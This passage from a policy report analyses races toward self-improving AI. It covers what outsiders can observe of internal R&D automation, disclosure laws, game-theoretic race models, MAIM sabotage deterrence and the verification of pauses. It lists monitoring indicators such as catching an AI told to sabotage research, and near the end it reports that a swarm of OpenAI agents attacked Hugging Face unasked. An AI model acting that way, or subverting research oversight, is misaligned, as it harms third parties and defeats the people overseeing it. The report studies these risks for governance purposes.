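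None of the large developers appears to have admitted to cutting a safety test short because it expected leads to compound, though a company that had done so would be unlikely to disclose it. The public record therefore supports the claim that developers think they would lose a lot by waiting while their rivals continued. It doesn't yet show that the prospect of self-improvement has made them less willing to wait than ordinary competition would. The best evidence would be how long each company tests a new model before its own researchers may use it, and whether that period shrinks as automated research improves.

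## What rivals and governments can see

Rivals and governments normally can't find out most of the facts that would show whether a self-improvement loop is under way, such as how long a company tests a new model before letting its own researchers use it. They have to judge from public signals, which tend to arrive late and usually have more than one explanation. Governments can also demand information, but current laws require companies to disclose little about the pace of research.

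### Why the loop is hard to observe

After a company releases a model to the public, customers report problems, researchers run tests and journalists write about the results. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders get none of these signals when only employees use a model, so they depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

Internal models can also change more gradually than public ones. Customers want a product that stays stable between versions, but a company can keep retraining an internal model on its own code, connect it to more tools and split it into variants for different jobs. The model may go from being an experiment to doing much of the research without a clear date for the change.

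Software progress may leave no physical trace either. An eightfold gain in efficiency can multiply a company's AI workforce without new buildings or more electricity, so satellite photographs will look the same. The company can also move chips from serving customers to its own research. Customers might notice tighter usage limits, but a surge in sales would also cause those.

The most informative records are also the ones companies most want to keep from competitors, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed. Rivals may sometimes know more than governments because they can hire one another's staff. But new employees know their old company's work only up to the day they left, and rapid self-improvement would soon make that knowledge out of date.

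### Signals from outside

| Signal | What it could show | Likely delay | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark scores | How capable released models are | Until release, which may come months after internal use begins | Developers may train on similar questions or leave out weak results |
| Time between releases | Whether development cycles are getting shorter | Several releases | A company can hold a model back, or release smaller upgrades more often |
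| Size of data centres | How much computing power a company could use | Visible during construction, but reflects decisions made years earlier | Says nothing about better software or what the chips are doing |
| Hiring | Whether AI is replacing researchers | Months or longer | Staff numbers also depend on money and on how useful AI makes each person |
| Publications | Which methods a company has found | Months, or never | Silence can mean secrecy or a lack of results |
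| Share of computing power kept for internal use | Whether AI is doing more of the research | Short if the company reports it, long if outsiders must estimate it | Internal use includes work other than research |

The share of computing power that companies keep for internal use is probably the most direct of these signals, because AI systems need it to do research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that automation could shift computing power towards running models internally. They think outside organisations could start using public sources to estimate how companies divide their computing power and how many researchers they employ.

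Staff numbers are harder to interpret. A fall in the number of researchers suggests that AI is taking over their work, but the company might be short of money. A rise doesn't rule out automation, since good AI tools can make each researcher more valuable.

A rival would learn more by combining signals. If a company's staff and hardware stopped growing while its models improved faster, the most likely explanation would be better software. But the leading companies have been adding both staff and hardware, so an outsider can't easily tell how much each factor contributes. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic only because it had the company's records.

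METR also found that including unreleased models raised its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to 1.9, a small change compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Outsiders who saw only the public models would have been further off about how capable Anthropic's best model was. A fixed release delay hides more capability when progress is faster. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year on the capability index. At that pace, a company whose best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one is hiding nearly ten points, compared with about five at the earlier pace.

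### Indicators that companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators, most of which only the companies themselves could measure well:

| How a company would collect them | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams on those tasks; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computation needed for a given score |
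| Surveys | Staff views on their use of AI and its effect on productivity; AI's part in high-stakes research decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Company-wide records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions that AI may take with or without human approval |

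Many of these measures concern how well people oversee the research. The most useful one for judging its pace is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, because it tracks algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles one year and quadruples the next, progress has sped up. Computing's share of spending is a better indicator of automation. A company that raises computing from 60% to 80% of its research budget may be replacing people with machines, though it may also be paying more for chips.

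Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that no single indicator tracks automation perfectly. Some indicators may also be too sensitive to publish, so they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's part in high-stakes decisions, incidents of subversion, uses of computing power and the share of spending that goes to computing.

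Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, identify three quantities that nobody reports systematically:

- the share of AI research that is automated
- the computing power that goes to experiments directed by AI
- how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI generated

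Whether AI or people supply the ideas may be the best indicator of the self-improvement loop, since AI could write nearly all of a company's code while people still supplied every important idea. RAND's list overlaps with the one Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish.

Some companies already publish figures of this kind, such as Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of automation that would trigger limits. So a rival can read that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research but can't tell what Anthropic would do at 50%.

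Better data might not end the disagreement either. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wants more access to such indicators but warns that experts interpret them using different assumptions about how AI research works. One expert might see a rise in AI-led research as the start of an intelligence explosion, while another might think that AI had finished the easy tasks and progress would soon slow.

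### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper examined how laws in the United States and the European Union treat internal deployment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act explicitly mention internal deployment. In Europe, the AI Act sets the obligations, and a code of practice for general-purpose AI details what developers who sign it must do.

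| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but it doesn't define "extensive" use | Yes, with the same gap | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| What must developers report regularly? | A confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every quarter | The same | A general description of their safety processes, with a detailed report only for models they put on the market |
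| When must they report incidents? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | After serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |

This is the law as Kwon and Casper described it in January 2026. Some details may have changed, because New York finalised its act later. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

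Both American laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word, so a developer could argue that months of heavy use are still ordinary development. The European rules exempt systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption should cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models, but these boundaries are untested.

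A model can also change a lot between reports. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then retrains it daily and keeps giving it new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it has no duty to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary. The European code ties new assessments to changes in capability instead of the calendar, but it also lets developers decide which changes are large enough to require one.

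Regulators have few ways to check what developers send them. The California and New York laws require summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither provides for independent verification. New York requires developers to register, which shows whom the law covers but not which internal models they have. California has no register, but its law protects employees who report dangers, which New York's does not. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they could use that power on a purely internal system only if they knew it existed.

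These laws have a more basic limitation for judging a race, because they cover risk, and a company could describe its risks every quarter without stating how fast its research is going. The quarterly summaries are also confidential, so a rival company or a foreign government learns nothing from them. In their article on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues observe that existing rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators to report. They suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as the United States already does with nuclear plants and banks.

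### When information makes a race safer

It might seem obvious that everyone would be safer if rivals could see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues showed that openness can instead make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended their model to races between two states in which luck also matters. State 1 wins with probability:

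e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety level, as in the original model. The number m, called decisiveness, measures how reliably a higher k leads to victory. A state whose k is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 95% when m is 30.

When both states' capabilities become public, the states may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and drop their precautions to get ahead. If m is low, even level states gain little from dropping precautions, so openness makes the race safer than it would be if each state knew only its own capability. If m is high, a small advantage nearly decides the race, and openness can make it more dangerous. In one example with very hostile states, openness switches from making the race safer to making it more dangerous at an m of about 6.

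Self-improvement could make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress probably also believe that decisiveness is high. If leads compound, a small early advantage is more likely to decide the outcome, so disclosure that would calm an ordinary race might intensify this one. However, a lucky discovery could compound too, which would make victory depend less on starting resources. Nobody has estimated the decisiveness parameter, m, for AI.

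The model also has each state choose its safety level only once, so it can't show what happens when rivals watch each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long, a firm gains little by stopping, because its rival will keep taking risks for some time before responding, so both may race until disaster.

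Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, though. A firm that would find out almost immediately loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first. If each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational enough to stop, a small improvement in transparency can lead both to wait, preventing an early stop that would otherwise have been possible. A larger improvement makes the early stop possible again, because each firm can count on the other to respond quickly if it stops first.

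### Overestimating and underestimating a rival

The missile race of the 1950s shows what can happen when a state overestimates its rival. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues report that he hoped to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The Americans hurried to build their own, and in 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40.

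But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, mostly after it had discovered the mistake, so the false estimate can't explain the whole build-up. It may have helped start a programme that was then hard to stop. That would be a warning for AI companies too, because data centres ordered out of fear will still be there after the fear has passed.

The United States made the opposite mistake with satellites. It knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made speed a priority, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months.

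The four-month lag caused by the mistake did little harm because a satellite doesn't help to build the next one. In the earlier example of a self-improvement loop with r at 1.5, the software of a follower four months behind is 2.4 times worse than the leader's when the leader has twelve months left, and 125 times worse when the leader has one month left.

This difference affects how likely a developer that can't see its rival must think the danger is before hurrying makes sense. Suppose hurrying always sets the developer back 1 unit, but prevents a loss of L units if the rival is about to pull away. If the developer thinks the probability of that is p, hurrying is worthwhile when p times L is more than 1. If L is 5, p must be above 20%. If compounding leads raise L to 50, p only has to be above 2%.

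At a probability of 5%, such a developer would hurry when L is 50 but not when L is 5, and if its estimate is accurate, 19 out of 20 alarms like this would be false. Slow signals make the problem worse, because a developer that waits for a clear sign may find that hurrying no longer helps, so it has to act while p is still low. The calculation leaves out the shared danger from haste, which would weaken the case for hurrying and could reverse the decision.

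Underestimating a rival doesn't always do harm. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the secrecy helped to avoid a race because the country's rivals didn't know how far behind they were. They chose this case to illustrate their model, so it is weak evidence that the model is correct. Still, a government that discovers a foreign self-improvement programme early gains time to respond, and it may respond by starting a race that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

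### What disclosure gives away

Disclosure can calm a rival by lowering its estimate of the danger. Suppose a company could show that its recent progress came almost entirely from new hardware. A rival that had put the chance of a takeoff at 5% might lower that estimate to 1%, and would then have no reason to hurry even if L were 50.

To be convincing, however, the company would have to reveal a lot about how it works. Even a breakdown of how it uses its computing power could help competitors. If it had moved half its experiments to one kind of training, they would guess that it had found something valuable there. Anthropic let METR publish that its progress had roughly doubled but withheld the causes. That protects its methods, but it gives rivals a reason for alarm without the details to judge whether the speed-up can continue.

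Companies sometimes reveal their progress voluntarily. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists motives that economists have studied, such as showing strength, persuading competitors to drop out and preventing others from patenting an idea. Voluntary announcements are therefore poor evidence of progress, since a company gains most from them when it is ahead or wants to seem ahead. Khrushchev's boast was meant to show strength, but it helped provoke the build-up he wanted to prevent.

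Confidential reports to officials or auditors keep a company's methods from its competitors, but they also give those competitors no reassurance. Publishing only industry-wide figures is a compromise, though an average can hide the one company that everyone is worried about. If five companies start at the same pace and one triples its pace while the other four don't change, the average rises to only 1.4 times what it was.

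A leader might also share knowledge on purpose. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, recommends that companies publish information about trends and risks in automated research, and that Congress legislate for more transparency about how companies manage those risks. One of its tests for a good policy is that it doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. Voluntary disclosure fails this test if only the cautious companies take part. A legal requirement would apply to every company in the country, but foreign rivals could still read the reports without publishing any of their own.

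## How states might try to stop a rival's takeoff

A government that discovers a rival's programme to build self-improving AI can race against it, negotiate, or try to stop it by force. The threat of force can affect the race even if nobody attacks, because a state that expects an attack may slow down, or may hide its work and speed up.

### Why an early attack can look cheaper

The case for attacking early assumes that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains that for this to happen, military capability would have to jump too quickly for other states to keep up, and the new systems would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, considers nuclear deterrence the most important part of the race, because the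 winner won't rule the world if deterrence survives, and everyone is in danger if AI breaks it, whoever wins.

If the advantage is decisive, a rival has to attack before the system exists, because afterwards it can no longer threaten the system's owner. It may have to act on weak evidence, since an attack can become less likely to succeed while it waits for better intelligence. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that a foreign project will soon let its owner dominate everyone else, and counts that as a loss of 100. If an attack would succeed 60% of the time, it prevents an expected loss of 18. That is more than the expected loss of 10 from retaliation, so attacking looks worthwhile. Six months later, better intelligence might raise the 30% to 90%, but the project may be so far along that an attack succeeds only 10% of the time. Attacking would then prevent an expected loss of 9, which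 is less than the expected loss from retaliation.

This result depends heavily on the invented figure of 10 for the losses from attacking. At 20, the early attack isn't worthwhile either, and between nuclear powers the losses could be enormous. But Katzke and Futerman think a government might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war, especially if the attack used cyber or conventional weapons.

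### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning this impulse into a system of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed about to give a rival dominance, and each would hold back from pursuing dominance because it expected the others to sabotage its own project.

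MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if the victim never finds out who sabotaged its project.

States would escalate in steps:

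1. covert sabotage of the project
2. open cyberattacks
3. physical attacks on data centres or their power supply
4. wider hostilities, including attacks on things unrelated to AI

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for starting with mild measures. They give the rival a chance to back down, and they let the attacker find out whether they are enough. Each step also shows that the attacker is willing to go further.

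For these measures to work, states need to recognise when a project has become dangerous. The clearest trigger in the proposal is fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". Their example is thousands of AI systems doing all the research themselves. A foreign government would therefore have to learn whether people still direct the work, roughly how many AI systems are doing it, and where the hardware is. Software progress is hard to see from outside, so this would probably take spies or inspectors.

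Security at AI companies would also have to stay within a narrow range. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it must be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for other states to monitor and sabotage the project. A company that protects itself well against theft could unintentionally make that monitoring and sabotage too difficult.

### Whether there would be time

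Deterrence also has to be fast enough. A state can stop a takeoff only if

time to detect + time to decide + time for sabotage to work < time the leader needs

The two examples below use takeoffs described earlier. In the slow one, calculated by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster about 17 months after full automation. In the fast one, from Eth and Davidson, r is 3 and the equation reaches infinity on day 81. The examples use these endpoints as deadlines for convenience, though neither is the same as military dominance. The rival notices the slow takeoff when progress has doubled in speed, and the fast one when the second doubling of software ends. The times the rival needs to decide and to carry out sabotage are invented.

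| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 9.5 months | 49 days |
| Decide | 1 month | 30 days |
| Sabotage takes effect | 2 months | 60 days |
| **Total** | **12.5 months** | **139 days** |
| Time the leader needs | 17 months | 81 days |
| Result | 4.5 months to spare | 58 days too late |

In the slow case, the rival meets the deadline only if it sees the change as it happens. If it learns of the change five months late, the total rises to 17.5 months and it misses the deadline in this case too.

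To stop the fast takeoff, a state would have to prepare in advance. The response would take 28 days if inspectors reported full automation within two weeks, leaders took a week to confirm a plan they had already agreed on, and sabotage took another week. That schedule would give the government one week to find out whether the inspectors' report was a mistake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that governments are slow and may not develop the means of sabotage in time.

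Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. The sum supports them if the recursion takes years. If it takes two or three months, the attacker would need to have done almost everything beforehand.

Even successful sabotage may only slow a project down. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Suppose an attack on day 60 of the fast takeoff destroyed 11% of the leader's hardware, and that research speed is proportional to hardware. The remaining 21 days would stretch to almost 24. Destroying half the hardware would stretch them to only 42.

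However, a short delay might be enough if the aim is to stop a rival from getting far ahead. If the follower is three months behind, delaying the leader by three months removes the lead. A defence of MAIM posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* similarly argues that the gap between states is what threatens their security. On this view, even stealing a model counts as sabotage, because it shrinks the gap. But neither a short delay nor theft does much to reduce the danger that people lose control of the technology, since both sides may still build it.

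### The objections to MAIM

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. AI takes over research gradually, so the trigger would be less clear than a nuclear launch. In what diplomats call salami slicing, a company might automate 60% of its research, then 80%, then 95%, without any single step seeming to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that full automation is a usable red line and that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival seems to want to test the limit. Governments could clarify their AI red lines through regular talks and, if those failed, through the first small acts of sabotage.

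A vague red line probably works better for deterring attacks on power grids than for deterring AI research. A state can easily avoid attacking a power grid, but it may not know when using AI for ordinary programming has become the forbidden kind of research. MIRI points out that a model trained to be the best programmer will probably also be better at AI research, so a company could approach the red line while building a commercial product.

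MIRI also thinks that full automation is far too late a trigger. It would prefer states to restrict the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which are easier to monitor. This would give everyone much more time but delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier red lines might become necessary, and say better transparency would make them possible.

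Getting that transparency could be difficult. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. But MIRI calls this circular, because without inspections a state may not know when to carry out its threat. The state might then have to threaten something else, such as parts of the economy unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look a lot like blackmail.

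Computing power may be hard to find or destroy. Wildeford and Delaney say that data centres could be built underground, training could be spread across many sites, and a company could move its work or rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They think a project trying to protect itself against all of this would fall behind its competitors.

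This reply is persuasive for a project that needs the newest and largest data centres, but weaker for a loop that runs on software improvements, which reduce the computing power needed to do the same research. MAIM's defenders seem to recognise this problem, since the reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power centralised and vulnerable so that deterrence continues to work.

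The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter a state even if sabotage works most of the time. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as it would if someone else destroyed it. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, a state that carries on has a 20% chance of winning instead of none, and if it fails it is little worse off than if it had stopped. The threat therefore deters the state only if trying brings some further penalty.

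Specialists distinguish between deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. MIRI expects that sabotage would not make a rival's project likely enough to fail, so states would have to threaten punishment, which is more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. A determined state would have to spend money protecting its project, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. It might also choose less dangerous methods if rivals made clear that full automation carried the highest risk of attack.

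Any attack could start a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a very damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat wouldn't be credible. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold worries that states can't see each other's progress well and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Rehman and his colleagues fear that bad intelligence could lead to a premature attack.

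Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers exist but blame the race for superintelligence, which they say would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They argue that agreed steps and regular communication would make states less likely to panic. That is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence, which would also make an attack based on a false alarm easier to justify.

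MAIM would also become more dangerous if defences improved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether repeated sabotage would be viable. *Against racing to AGI* considers a scenario in which projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, leaving states with only missile threats.

### Winning first

Aschenbrenner also believes superintelligence would give decisive power to whoever controls it, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the United States and its allies must build it first. He would rather trust democratic institutions than an authoritarian government with that power, and he hopes America's constitutional tradition would let very different values flourish.

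Export controls are the main way to preserve a lead without attacking anyone. The United States can slow China's research by limiting its access to advanced chips, even if Chinese researchers have equally good ideas. If self-improvement makes leads compound, as Amodei thinks possible, that handicap grows over time. Controls also make a stolen model less useful.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want chip controls for a different reason, to keep chips away from rogue actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That aim fits better with MAIM, because states can deter each other only if each keeps some ability to respond. A country left far behind by chip controls may decide it can't win the race and has more to gain from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing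 its rivals' best models.

Chip controls also take effect slowly. They limit the chips a rival can buy for future data centres, but not what it can do with the chips it already has. Controls imposed only after a two-month takeoff had begun would barely affect the result.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's case make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence would let America dominate China, China has good reason to attack the American project before it finishes. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

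- China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, in which case it isn't racing and America has less reason to race.
- China doesn't know how close the project is, which is unlikely for something that needs so much energy, hardware and staff.
- China thinks it can win, which means the race is close and leaves no comfortable lead for safety.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. China might steal the project's results, as the Soviet Union stole important information from the Manhattan Project, and America would then be paying for research that helps its rival. But if China can't steal the results, it has a stronger reason to attack.

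Katzke and Futerman also think a technology powerful enough to defeat every rival would be especially hard to control, because a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress. Even if the system were controlled, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power at home, so a project meant to defend democracy could make a coup much easier.

They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the Stag Hunt. The payoffs below follow their explanation rather than the printed table, which swaps the two unequal outcomes. That swap would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.

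| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, that chance must be more than one in two. Katzke and Futerman say their argument holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint. A mild preference does make restraint possible, but it requires much more trust than a strong one.

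Another of their examples shows how inspections could create that trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Washington considers losing control and China building it equally bad, so it builds. If inspections lowered its estimate of China's chance to 5%, holding back would be safer.

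The argument is strongest against someone who believes both that superintelligence would be decisive and that America can race towards it safely. But Katzke and Futerman may have missed a way around it, since China might understand the danger and still be too afraid to attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe such a strategy for America, in which it would protect its projects, hide their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

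The speed of takeoff is also a problem for both sides of the debate. If a fast takeoff would leave no time to respond, a fearful government might attack on the basis of a forecast alone, and it could easily start a war over a self-improvement loop that was never going to accelerate.

### What war games have found

Nobody has observed states responding to an AI takeoff, so researchers have turned to tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies as a scenario unfolds. Katzke and Futerman cite a game by Ross Gruetzemacher and his colleagues in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher's group thinks those states would feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already guaranteed that each country would keep its autonomy after the technology arrived.

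MIRI's critique describes a less dramatic pattern in two other exercises, one based on the *AI 2027* scenario. The American and Chinese players often covertly sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects continued more slowly, and the situation was fairly stable. The writer hadn't yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or physical strikes stopped AI development, though he admits his sample is limited.

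These games support the fear that followers will attack, but they are weak evidence about whether attacks would work. The people who design or run a game must decide how much damage sabotage does and how quickly a project recovers, and both are in dispute. A player can also order a strike without risking a real city. The games are more useful for finding plans that fail when an opponent responds than for estimating the probability of war. Chan and colleagues want governments to run games specifically about an intelligence explosion, which could at least show how long officials take to decide.

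### What Washington and Beijing believe

Public evidence about how the American and Chinese governments view self-improvement is thin, and much of it is old. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. But in December of that year, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea had not yet had much influence on American policy. Most politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

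Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national security analysts understand AI's strategic importance and the danger of an intelligence recursion. They assume, without offering direct evidence, that Chinese analysts are equally alert. Katzke and Futerman say that Chinese strategists emphasise a balance in which each nuclear power remains vulnerable to the other. A technology that removed America's vulnerability would threaten that balance, but that doesn't show whether Beijing expects self-improvement to produce one.

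MIRI asks why we don't already see states going beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. Governments may not believe that a takeoff is near, or they may believe it but consider an attack too dangerous. They may also be carrying out sabotage that nobody has noticed. These explanations have very different implications for the race, but the two governments' public silence is consistent with all of them. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues were still urging states to clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research.

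## Whether the parties could agree to slow down

Governments that find both racing and sabotage too dangerous could try to agree on a slowdown. If they are in a Stag Hunt, each would keep to the agreement as long as it trusted the others to do the same. Anthropic's condition in June 2026, quoted in Fortune, was that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stop on the same terms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, this would require a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, agreed thresholds for what counts as too fast, and a body with the standing to call a pause. None of these existed at the time.

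### What a pause has to stop

A leader can use part of its lead for safety work only if it knows how large the lead is. Suppose it thinks it is six months ahead and stops for four months. If it was actually three months ahead, it resumes a month behind. It also needs to know how fast the follower is moving, because a follower whose AI has doubled its pace will catch up in half the time.

A pause in large training runs also leaves researchers free to improve algorithms through small experiments. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some but by no means all of the delay. If such research ran at half its usual speed during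 a six-month pause, the pause would delay software progress by only three months.

Companies could also use the idle chips for more experiments, though this may matter less than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Moving all of that to experiments would have raised the share for experiments from 90% to 100%, an increase of about 11%.

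### Six months of cheating

Suppose two developers agree to stop all work on capabilities, including small experiments, for six months. Each would otherwise double its algorithmic efficiency in that time. One stops, and the other continues in secret.

At normal speed, the cheating developer gains six months of progress. At twice that speed, which is roughly what METR estimates for Anthropic compared with its earlier pace, it gains a year's worth. The value of that depends on where it started:

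| Cheating developer's position before the pause | After six months at normal speed | After six months at twice normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 6 months ahead, software 2 times as efficient | 12 months ahead, software 4 times as efficient |
| 6 months behind | Level | 6 months ahead, software 2 times as efficient |
| 12 months behind | 6 months behind | Level |

Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. So a Chinese developer that cheated on a pause by working at twice the normal speed could erase even a twelve-month American lead before the pause ended.

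These figures assume a constant speed. If the returns to research effort, r, are 1.5 and the cheating developer begins with twelve months left before the equation reaches infinity, its software improves eightfold during a six-month pause at normal speed. At twice that speed, the equation reaches infinity on the last day of the pause. No real project could improve infinitely, but the example shows why checking at the end of the pause might be useless.

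Suppose the honest developer can tolerate its rival secretly gaining three months' worth of progress. It has three months to detect the cheating and respond if the rival works at normal speed, but only six weeks if the rival works twice as fast. METR needed eleven weeks to assess the pace of progress at Anthropic, which had invited it in and given it data. In that time, a rival working twice as fast would gain about five months' worth of progress.

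Inspections that are frequent enough at first may also become too infrequent as AI progress speeds up. With r at 1.5, a developer that works in secret for a month at normal speed improves its software 1.3-fold if it starts with twelve months left, and 3.4-fold if it starts with three months left. And as AI does more of the research, a secret project needs fewer employees, so there are fewer people who might report it.

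### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slowing AI progress without halting training in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which linked to a July 2026 open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to.

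His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

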